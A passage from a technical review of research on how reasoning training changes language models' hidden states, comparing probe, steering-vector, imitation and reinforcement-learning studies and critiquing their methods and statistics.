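But a steering vector can raise scores just by changing the opening of an answer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for a single layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed over half of the gap to full training, largely by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the unsteered model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The model could evidently solve these problems already. Some of the effect of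 Venhoff and colleagues' general vector may come from similar changes.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) supports the split between the two kinds of training. Cai, Cao and colleagues froze a model and trained one vector per layer to imitate a teacher. When the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks. With other teachers the vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed. A fixed vector adds the same correction to every token, so it can't reproduce changes that depend heavily on the context. However, the starting models (DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Qwen3 models) could already reason at length, so the result applies to additional reinforcement learning and not to the step from a base model to a reasoning model.

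The same limit applies to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), which studied Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a thinking mode. Reinforcement learning with thinking switched off improved their answers, largely by bringing back behaviour from the thinking mode. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the original hidden-state values along a small set of directions removed most of the gain. Transferring the trained values to the original model reproduced a considerable part of it. The training clearly taught the model when to use a skill it already had, but that skill came from earlier reasoning training and not necessarily from pretraining.

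A comparison of outputs also suggests that the advantage of reasoning models comes mostly from a few decisions. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, about 8% of words accounted for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. Most of these words came early, when the model was choosing an approach. This fits the claim about timing, but a model may also need new knowledge to choose well.

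Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* that the change is less local, and that training reorganises how hidden states develop over a whole trace in both the Llama pair and Qwen models. Their finding doesn't rule out reuse, since a model could reorganise its reasoning around directions it already had.

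## Probing one model family before and after reasoning training

Harrasse and colleagues measured each model on reasoning it had written itself, so the differences they found could come from the text, the weights or both. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They probed seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family before the models had written anything and again at successive points in their reasoning. Then they gave one model text written by other models.

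| Model | Trained from | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | none after general pretraining |
| Math | Base | more pretraining, on mathematics |
| Instruct | Base | instruction tuning |
| Math-Instruct | Math | instruction tuning |
| R1-Distill | Math | imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces |
| OpenR1 | Math-Instruct | imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces |
| SimpleRL | Math | reinforcement learning on checked answers |

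The last three are the reasoning models, which all descend from Math. The researchers repeated some experiments on six Qwen2.5-1.5B models and four Llama-3.1-8B models. In the Llama family, the instruction-tuned model and both reasoning models were trained directly from the base model.

### A probe that takes a question

Two of the four tasks, Zebra puzzles and MuseD, are artificial. In Zebra puzzles, the model must use clues to work out who lives where in a row of houses, with four or five houses at the hardest level. MuseD problems chain 3 to 25 syllogisms, and the hardest level adds irrelevant premises. The third task, MATH, uses competition problems, each with a correct answer and a wrong one generated by a program. The control, HaluEval, is a set of factual questions that need little reasoning. Every task has a true-false and a multiple-choice version.

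An ordinary linear probe detects one fixed property, but here each problem has its own question, such as whether Alice lives in house 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a short query after the problem, with "House 1" and "alice" between new marker tokens. They took the final layer's hidden state at the last token of this query and used a linear classifier to turn it into a probability for each answer.

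The markers are new to the model, so the researchers trained the markers' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) together with the classifier. They froze the network's layers and let the embeddings of ordinary tokens shift only along four directions shared by all tokens.

With this extra freedom, the probe might learn to solve the puzzles itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is too small for that. If the network knows nothing about the labels and the labels are random, a probe that can store P bits has an expected training accuracy on N true-false examples of at most

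1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) · P/N).

With 20,000 training puzzles, this limit reaches 100% when P is about 14,400 bits. The true-false classifier has 7,168 weights, and the four shared directions have another 14,336. If each of these numbers stores even one bit, the total is 21,504 bits, and the formula rules out nothing.

Fitting the same probe to a network with random weights is a better test:

| Task | Majority guess | Random network | Pretrained model |
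|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, true-false, hard | 50.0% | 52.2% | 60.3% |
| Zebra, multiple-choice, hard | 22.2% | 25.0% | 37.0% |
| MuseD, multiple-choice, hard | 25.0% | 35.3% | 89.1% |
| MuseD, multiple-choice, medium | 25.0% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| MATH, true-false | 50.0% | 53.7% | 64.9% |
| HaluEval, true-false | 50.0% | 52.3% | 60.0% |

The random network did little better than guessing on most tasks, so the probe can't solve those tasks without the pretrained weights. Multiple-choice MuseD is an exception, though Zhang and colleagues make this claim about all the tasks.

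The wording of the syllogisms may explain the exception. A valid syllogism has a negative conclusion only if one of its premises is negative, and something similar usually holds for "there exists". At the easy and medium levels every premise is necessary, so the presence of "not" and "exists" is almost enough to predict the answer. Irrelevant premises make this shortcut unreliable at the hard level, where the random network also did worse. The pretrained model may therefore have reached 100% with much less deduction than it seems.

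### Before the first written word

For each task, Zhang and colleagues report the largest improvement over Base by any of the other six models. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Task | Gain in probe accuracy | Gain in written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, true-false, hard | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| Zebra, multiple-choice, hard | 2.95 | 12.75 |
| MuseD, true-false, hard | 3.56 | 19.96 |
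| MATH, true-false | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, multiple-choice | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| HaluEval, true-false | 2.42 | 10.81 |

In all 16 versions of the tasks, probe accuracy rose less than a quarter as much as the accuracy of the written answers. On the hardest true-false puzzles, it may not have improved. The best of six results was a gain of 2.05 points, and with 2,000 test puzzles, the sampling error in the difference between two models is roughly 1.5 points. The probe started at 60% on these puzzles, so it had plenty of room to improve. The easy and medium MuseD problems can't show improvement because Base already scored 100% on them.

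The researchers summarise the gains in probe accuracy as typically below 5%, but the largest gains on MATH were 10.75 and 12.05 points. These may come from additional mathematical pretraining rather than reasoning training. One of the six models compared, Math, had this pretraining, and according to the paper's appendix, probe accuracy on MATH and zebra puzzles sometimes fell after reasoning training. In the Llama family, which has no model with extra mathematical pretraining, the largest gains on MATH were only 4.15 and 1.85 points. But the small Qwen family does have such a model, and its gains were about as small (4.50 and 1.90), so the explanation is uncertain.

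The gains in written answers probably overstate how much better the models became at reasoning. On multiple-choice MATH, the best model beat Base by 54.25 points, so Base can't have scored above 45.75%, which is less than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Base must often have failed to give an answer in the required form, so some of the improvement comes from following instructions. This can't easily explain the whole gap between the two columns, but it makes the ratio between them hard to interpret.

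Zhang and colleagues also note that the probe beat the written answers on 10 of the 16 tasks, and they infer that the models have latent reasoning ability they often fail to use. This comparison favours the probe, which trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the model had to answer from a prompt. A pretrained model may hold useful partial information about a puzzle without being able to solve it.

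The initial hidden states also did not predict well which problems a model would later get right. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that the probe gives the correct answer a higher probability on a problem the model solves than on one it fails; random guessing would score 0.5. On the hard true-false versions of Zebra and MuseD and on true-false MATH, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.59 for Instruct and 0.51 to 0.57 for R1-Distill. This probe was for the correct answer, and one for the answer the model itself will give may do better.

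### As the reasoning proceeds

Zhang and colleagues split each response at its line breaks to follow the hidden states during generation. They gave the model the problem with a growing portion of the response, added the query and retrained the probe.

On zebra puzzles and MATH, probes identified the correct answer more accurately as the reasoning went on. Accuracy rose most in R1-Distill and OpenR1, which also reached the highest final accuracy, and much less in the non-reasoning models. On the factual questions, probe accuracy stayed about the same. The main trends also appeared in the Llama and small Qwen families.

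On MuseD, by contrast, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly at the start, but its accuracy declined during the reasoning, most in the strong reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can degrade a judgement that was already good. Another possibility is that a long, unfinished trace makes it harder for information from the premises to reach the last hidden state.

The models could write up to about 32,000 tokens, but memory limits forced the researchers to cut the context at 5,120, so many of the traces may have been unfinished. The cut affects long traces most, so it probably affected the reasoning models more. After the reasoning, the AUC for true-false MATH rose to 0.90 in R1-Distill, but on the hard true-false zebra puzzles it reached only 0.62, compared with 0.86 for Instruct. The puzzle AUC may be low because R1-Distill solved many of the puzzles after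 the cut.

Probe accuracy could also rise simply because the trace states the answer. If the trace already contains the sentence "Alice lives in house 1", the probe needs only a hidden state that reflects this sentence. The researchers do not report a classifier trained only on the words of the trace, which would show how much information the hidden states add to the text. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows how high probe accuracy can mislead. Its probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy at layer 32, but differences in task format entirely explained the separation.

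Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning fundamentally reshapes the hidden states, because the probe's probabilities before reasoning hardly correlate with those after it. On the hard tasks and MATH, the early probabilities explained at most 10% of the variance in the late ones. But where the first probe does little better than guessing, much of the variation in its probabilities is noise, so the correlation would probably be low even if the hidden states had changed in a simple way.

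### One model reading other models' text

The text-swapping experiment addresses the causes of the change more directly. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of Instruct fixed and gave it reasoning written by Base, by R1-Distill or by Instruct itself. In three further conditions, the reasoning was replaced by something that added computation but no relevant steps:

- a row of dots of the same length
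- the problem statement, repeated up to five times
- reasoning about an unrelated decryption problem, cut to the same length

They chose one task on which Instruct's probe accuracy normally falls during the reasoning (hard true-false MuseD), one on which it fluctuates (easy multiple-choice Zebra) and one on which it rises (multiple-choice MATH). None of the three substitutes improved the probe's accuracy. When Instruct read text from another model, the accuracy followed that model's curve more closely than Instruct's own. Even without reasoning training, Base also reached better hidden states when it read reasoning by the full DeepSeek-R1.

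This is good evidence that the text's content matters more than the number of tokens. It also suggests that the weights have little effect on how readable the answer is. Instruct and R1-Distill come from different branches of the family, so their weights differ by more than reasoning training, yet the curves still followed the text.

The evidence on the weights is less complete, because the experiment doesn't test every combination of model and text. For example, R1-Distill never reads the weaker models' text, and it might get more out of a poor trace than Instruct does. The results are also given as curves and plots, without an estimate of how much of the change the text explains. The preprint calls the meaning of the text the "dominant driver", while the abstract of Zhang and colleagues' published version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls it the "key driver".

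Larger models show the same dependence on content in their answers. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. They stopped each trace at ten different points, forced the model to choose an answer immediately, and compared the result with substitutes of the same length:

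| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model's full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

Shuffled traces kept some of the benefit, presumably because they still contained relevant words and numbers. Ballon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects. They measured only outputs, not hidden states, but their results make it less likely that the finding about content is limited to small models or logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues tested models only up to 8 billion parameters.

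### What the weights still change

Reasoning training seems to teach the model to write text from which it, or even the same model before this training, can reach a hidden state that contains the answer. The findings count against the claim that training reshapes representations mainly by teaching the model to work out the answer while reading the question. If it did, the initial probes should have improved much more.

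Training must still change something inside the network, because the weights determine what the model writes. If two models read the same text and give the next token different probabilities, their final hidden states or their unembeddings must differ. The difference may be small and occur mostly at a few decisive tokens. It may also relate to the model's next step rather than its answer, as the backtracking direction does. A probe for the correct answer would not detect the difference in any of these cases.

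Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe to every model, so their probes also can't detect a change of coordinates. Tsatsos (2026) measured such a change in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which compares four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with their DeepSeek-R1 distillations and instruction-tuned versions on identical prompts. The hidden states of a distilled model had a cosine similarity of only 0.79 to 0.96 with those of its base model, so distillation moves the hidden states noticeably even when the text stays the same.

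Tsatsos then trained a probe on each base model to separate harmful requests from safe ones. In the trained models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35°. The 90° rotation in the invented example made the old probe useless, but a rotation by a smaller angle θ leaves a fraction cos θ of the separation along the old direction, or 82% at 35°. The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most about 0.01.

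In the distilled models, 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety had rotated by comparable amounts, so this rotation looks like a general shift rather than one specific to harm. The study doesn't test whether a direction for the solution to a puzzle would survive as well. Recognising a harmful request is easier than solving a puzzle, and the probes seem to rely partly on alarming language, since in one test they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

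Another limit is that Zhang and colleagues probed only the last token's hidden state at the final layer, which the model uses to predict the next word. A middle layer or an earlier token might hold a partial solution that the final state no longer contains. If reasoning training improved those other states, the study would not have detected it.

### Flat and curved probes at the last layer

Some evidence suggests that the final layer of R1-Distill is unusual. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a short ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compares probes that place hidden states in flat (Euclidean) space with probes that place them in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Hyperbolic space suits trees because their branches also multiply exponentially.

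The experiment used 1,000 problems from PrOntoQA, whose proofs are chains of one to five steps. Each probe maps hidden states to points in five dimensions. Training adjusts the map so that the distance between two points matches the difference in their reasoning depth, by minimising

loss = Σ (predicted distance − true distance)² / Σ (true distance)².

The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. At layer 27, the last layer tested, the results were:

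| Model | Euclidean probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 |

*What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, a blog post by the same author, reports that the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 on the reasoning model up to layer 21, and that most of the decline in its score came between layers 25 and 27. Between those two layers, the effective number of dimensions of the hidden states fell from 45.5 to 25.8. In Instruct, it was still 43.1 at layer 27. The author attributes the decline in the probe's score to reasoning training compressing the final hidden states so much that Euclidean distances lose their resolution.

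If so, a linear probe at the final layer might underrate R1-Distill, and Zhang and colleagues probed it at that layer. But their probe separates classes and doesn't have to reproduce distances, so it may not have the same problem.

It is also doubtful that the reasoning model's hidden states are tree-like. The proofs are unbranched chains, which fit into flat space just as well as into hyperbolic space. The hyperbolic probe also rescales distances, which may help it handle vectors of very different lengths. The variance of these lengths roughly tripled between layers 25 and 27. In another test at layer 27, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" but only 0.468 on the last token. Loading both models in 4-bit precision could also have distorted the hidden states.

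The main problem with attributing the last-layer difference to reasoning training is that the reasoning model's parent is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the baseline is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The additional mathematical pretraining or the baseline's instruction tuning could also explain the difference. The blog post describes the baseline as coming from the same Qwen2.5 base and compares the two models as if only their training regime differed.

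Other measurements suggest that this matters. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, gave ten models the same prompts and estimated how tree-like the distances between their hidden states were. The method takes four points, divides them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and adds up the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest of the three sums are always equal. The statistic is therefore

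(largest sum − second-largest sum) / (2 × largest distance),

and lower values mean a more tree-like arrangement. For MATH problems, the median at the final layer was 0.476 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.549 for the base model and 0.600 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reasoning model's parent thus already differed from Instruct before any distillation.

The triangle inequality keeps the statistic at or below 0.5, but Yang and colleagues report values of up to 0.996 in the middle layers, so their calculation can't match the formula they print. The models still differed under the same procedure, which is enough reason not to substitute Instruct for the parent. Running the Euclidean and hyperbolic probes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would show whether the decline at the last layer began with distillation or was there before it.

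## Imitating traces compared with reinforcement learning

R1-Distill, trained by imitation, and SimpleRL, trained by reinforcement learning, started from the same model but trained on different problems, so the method alone can't account for the differences between them. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model from the same weights on the same problems and measured how much each one changed.

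### Matched models trained on mathematics

The researchers trained three models from Qwen3-14B-Base, using about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two models learned to imitate solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. One of these models learned from long traces written in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, and the other from solutions written without it. The researchers trained the third model with reinforcement learning on checked answers, using 16 attempts per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, though such a penalty is usual.

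These are average scores over four benchmarks in each group:

| Tasks | Base | Imitation (thinking) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper reports 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%. The non-reasoning group includes conversation and instruction following. Imitation seriously hurt performance on these tasks, although some of the drop is probably due to answer format. On HaluEval, which requires telling factual content from hallucinations, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing should score much higher, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected format.

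To measure drift in hidden states, Huan and colleagues ran the models on the same questions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept the top two directions at each layer. They then averaged each model's position along these directions over all layers and calculated its distance from the base model's position:

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
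|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (no thinking) | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Imitation (thinking) | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

On both kinds of reasoning task, reinforcement learning moved the hidden states about half as far as imitation of thinking traces did. On non-reasoning tasks the two distances were almost equal, but the reinforcement learning model gained 7.5 points and the imitation model lost 24.6. The imitation model without thinking moved three times as far on these tasks and lost less, 16.7 points. This drift in hidden states therefore doesn't explain the loss of general abilities.

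Drift is also a crude measure. Shifts in opposite directions at different layers cancel out, and it can miss states that rearrange around an unchanged average. The distances also depend on the size of a model's hidden states, which makes comparisons between model families unreliable. Among the released models studied, drift was usually smaller after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but there were exceptions. On non-reasoning tasks, it was 64.8 for General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, trained by reinforcement learning, and 7.5 for two 32-billion-parameter models trained by imitation.

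The differences in token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, were clearer. KL divergence is zero when two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ. On MATH500, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after imitation without thinking. On instruction following, it was 0.019 and 0.283, respectively.

They also checked how highly the base model ranked each token a trained model wrote. The average shift in rank was 0.98 for reinforcement learning and 10.6 for imitation without thinking. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-trained model produced 14 tokens whose rank had shifted, while an imitation model produced 158, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Part of that gap comes from length, since the imitation model wrote out its reasoning before the email.

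The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 50 times higher for imitation. Each rate is common for its method, but the higher one may have caused some of the drift. The experiment therefore compares two standard recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Reasoning models as a basis for text embeddings

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If reasoning training improves a model's general representations, the trained model should be a better starting point for an embedding model. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, using pairs of models from before and after reasoning training.

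They removed each model's output step, let every token attend in both directions, and averaged the final hidden states over the text. They then gave both members of a pair the same further training on 1.6 million examples, with the loss

−log [ exp(sim(q, p) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, d) / τ) ].

Here q is a query, p is the matching passage, d runs over p and the non-matching passages, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant set to 0.02. This contrastive training makes matching texts more similar under sim and other texts less similar.

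The table shows how much the score changes when the reasoning-trained model is the starting point. MTEB is a large collection of embedding tasks, and BRIGHT tests searches that require reasoning.

| Starting model and training | MTEB, multilingual | MTEB, code | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, reinforcement learning | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
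| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reinforcement learning | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, imitation | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |

Reinforcement learning gave no consistent advantage. Chan and colleagues call the two kinds of embedding model statistically identical, which slightly overstates their similarity. The gain of 0.45 on BRIGHT, for example, is over twenty times its standard deviation across three seeds. But the gains are small, and the larger ones come from models that could already reason before reinforcement learning.

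The 12-point loss after imitation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a single pair of models, and the trained one, Qwen3-0.6B, is a general-purpose release that was trained on much more than reasoning traces. Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly better than its base model on code and BRIGHT.

### Similarity at three levels

Similar scores could come from different hidden states, so Chan and colleagues also compared the states directly. Their main imitation pair was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its DeepSeek-R1 distillation. Their main reinforcement-learning pair was that distilled model and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which is the distilled model after a long run of reinforcement learning. The researchers gave every model the same Qwen3-32B solutions to hard mathematics problems and recorded its hidden states at every token and layer.

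At the representation level, they tested whether each coordinate carries the same information in both models by correlating its values in one model with its values in the other. They also found the rotation O that best maps one set of states X onto the other set Y, by minimising ‖XO − Y‖², and scored how close O comes to matching coordinates one to one. The 90-degree rotation in the invented example would get the top score of 1, because it turns each old coordinate into one new coordinate, apart from a sign. A 45-degree rotation would score 0, because it mixes the two coordinates equally.

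The geometry level ignores rotations. For the overall arrangement of the states, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the full tables of similarities between tokens in the two models. For the local arrangement, they found each token's k nearest neighbours in both models and calculated

overlap = neighbours in both sets / neighbours in either set.

If the two models share three of a token's five nearest neighbours, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

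At the function level, the researchers fitted a linear probe on one model to identify the topics of news articles, then applied it unchanged to the other model. This is the same test as applying the old probe after the hypothetical rotation.

Imitation changed the hidden states much more at all three levels. It mixed the coordinates, lowered CKA and made the old probe less accurate. Reinforcement learning left CKA high and the old probe largely usable, with some drift in the coordinates. The local neighbourhoods changed in both pairs:

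| Pair | Overlap, k = 5 | Overlap, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.052 | 0.132 |
| Imitation, after embedding training | 0.069 | 0.091 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.577 |
| Reinforcement learning, after embedding training | 0.451 | 0.531 |

After embedding training, the coordinates of the reinforcement-learning pair matched again, and the overall geometry became even more similar. The differences in local neighbourhoods remained. Chan and colleagues call them irreversible, which is a strong word for a result after one kind of further training. Two embedding models trained from the same starting model with different random seeds might also differ in many neighbours, so their overlap would be a useful baseline.

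A larger problem with comparing the pairs is that they are consecutive stages in the training of one model. Imitation turned a mathematics model into one that writes long traces, and reinforcement learning then improved that model. The later stage might have moved the hidden states less whichever method was used. The researchers also tested other reinforcement-trained models, including some trained directly from base models, and most of these kept their coordinates nearly intact. This makes training order a less likely explanation for the difference, but doesn't rule it out.

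A large change is not necessarily harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that distilled models also had the highest probe accuracy by the end of their reasoning.

### Whose text the model learns from

Imitation raises the probability of every token in the teacher's text, even those the model was unlikely to write. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the probability of text that the model wrote itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

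Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Discarding the failures and rescaling gives 80% A and 20% B. Imitating a teacher that always uses B gives 100% B. Both new models are always right, but they differ in their divergence from the old one:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new · ln(new / old).

The reweighted model has a divergence of ln 2 (0.69), and the imitator has a divergence of ln 10 (2.30). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding failures and rescaling gives the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right. Under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution that the model can represent.

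The experiments tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics, science questions and tool use. They covered dozens of models trained with different settings, which partly answers the objection about learning rates. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation both in training a model on its own answers and in using wrong ones, so the researchers tested these two factors separately on the science questions. A model trained only on its own correct answers behaved much like one trained with full reinforcement learning, while a model trained on right and wrong answers written by others behaved much like one trained by imitation. The source of the text therefore seems to matter more than the use of wrong answers.

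Divergence from the base model on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in a small image-classification experiment and 0.71 in the language models. In the small experiment, imitating the correct labels closest to the base model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The evidence is weaker for hidden states. In the same small experiment, the change in hidden activations predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.52 to 0.55, and the relationship differed between training methods. The mechanism is well supported as an explanation of output probabilities and forgetting. It is also a plausible explanation of changes in hidden states, and is consistent with the reuse hypothesis, but this experiment doesn't establish that it applies to them.

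Training a model on its own text also doesn't guarantee that it forgets less. In a simplified experiment with bell-shaped distributions, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that imitation can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the starting distribution has a single peak. With several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

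### Other models and contrary results

The most direct 2026 evidence on hidden states comes from Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on mathematics or programming. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, they averaged the hidden states for examples with the behaviour and for examples without it. They then calculated

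distance between the averages after training / distance before training.

Imitation lowered this ratio below 1 for several concepts, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the distances. Imitation changed 15 measures of behaviour by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning. Changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations of up to 0.95, but the data points are not independent because they include successive checkpoints from the same training runs.

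Adding a penalty for diverging from the starting model reduced the effects of imitation on both behaviour and hidden states. Elcock and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning also used such a penalty, so some of its advantage may come from the penalty. The penalty can't explain the results of Huan and colleagues or Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained without one.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the mathematics comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. They measured only outputs, and the ranking varied by task:

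| Benchmark | Qwen: base / imitation / reinforcement | Gemma: base / imitation / reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 / 63.0 / 33.1 | 25.9 / 31.4 / 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 | 38.1 / 32.8 / 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 / 18.8 / 35.3 | 30.5 / 8.9 / 30.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 / 22.0 / 59.6 | 69.3 / 23.9 / 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 / 4.1 / 22.7 | 43.3 / 9.3 / 52.6 |

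Imitation beat reinforcement learning by 30 points on AIME 2024. Huan and colleagues had used the same Qwen base model and found a small advantage for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting, for instance on instruction following. Imitation damaged Gemma more broadly than Qwen. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, Qwen3-32B, being a closer match for the Qwen student.

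The study also sorted solutions by strategy. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. This drop is expected if training concentrates on methods the model already has. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these may be rare strategies that 16 attempts missed.

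*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Imitation usually uses one correct solution per problem, while the paper's reinforcement learning used eight attempts. With one solution per problem, Qwen2.5-7B did worse on general reasoning after imitation than after reinforcement learning. It did about equally well when imitation used as many solutions as reinforcement learning had, about 138,000 including wrong ones. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning with the best mixture of training text, 90% from a reinforcement-trained version of the same model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

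This result is evidence against reinforcement learning having an inherent advantage, and it supports the explanation that the source of the text matters. With one solution per problem, text from the reinforcement-trained student worked better than text from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues' best recipe still depends on reinforcement learning to produce most of its training text.

Reinforcement learning may not keep a model close to its starting point when the task is new to the model. Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift in the language of the traces, while imitation does not. In their experiments, this drift appeared on reasoning tasks that required behaviour the base model could not already produce. Most of the comparisons above used mathematics problems that the starting model could sometimes solve, so they may underestimate how far reinforcement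 learning can move a model on harder tasks.

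## The path of hidden states while a model reasons

Huan and colleagues measured drift between average hidden states, which don't preserve the order in which a model reaches its states. Joining a reasoning trace's hidden states at one layer in sequence gives a path through hidden-state space. Several 2026 studies compare the shapes of such paths to find out whether reasoning training changes how a model gets from question to answer or only makes it write more before answering.

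One simple measure of shape is directness:

directness = distance from the first state to the last / total length of the path.

Suppose a path consists of a step of length 3 followed by a step of length 4 at a right angle to the first. The path is 7 long but its ends are 5 apart, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that returns to its starting point has a directness of 0.

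### Why long paths are less direct

A long path usually has low directness, whatever the model is doing. In a walk of N equal steps in random directions, the distance from the start grows roughly with √N and the path length grows with N. Directness, the ratio of the two, is therefore about 1/√N, which is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. The effect is probably stronger for hidden states because they stay within a limited region. Once a path has crossed that region, further steps add length but hardly any distance from the start, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the directness.

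Models write more on hard problems, so their hidden-state paths will seem less direct on those problems. Reasoning models also write more than other models, so comparing two models' paths without correcting for length largely measures how much each model wrote. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tested which differences remain after that correction.

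They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. To measure difficulty, they collected the results of 32 models and fitted a formula known as the Rasch model to each subject:

P(model solves problem) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher solves it 73% of the time. The resulting difficulties correlate moderately with existing labels such as competition ratings (rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.56).

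The researchers then compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned baselines. Each model attempted every problem five times, and they recorded its hidden states at every tenth token in five layers. For each model and layer, they fitted

directness = β₀ + β₁ · log N + residual,

where N is the number of tokens in the reasoning. A positive residual means that the path was more direct than is usual for its length. Their final measure is the rank correlation between these residuals and the difficulty of the problems.

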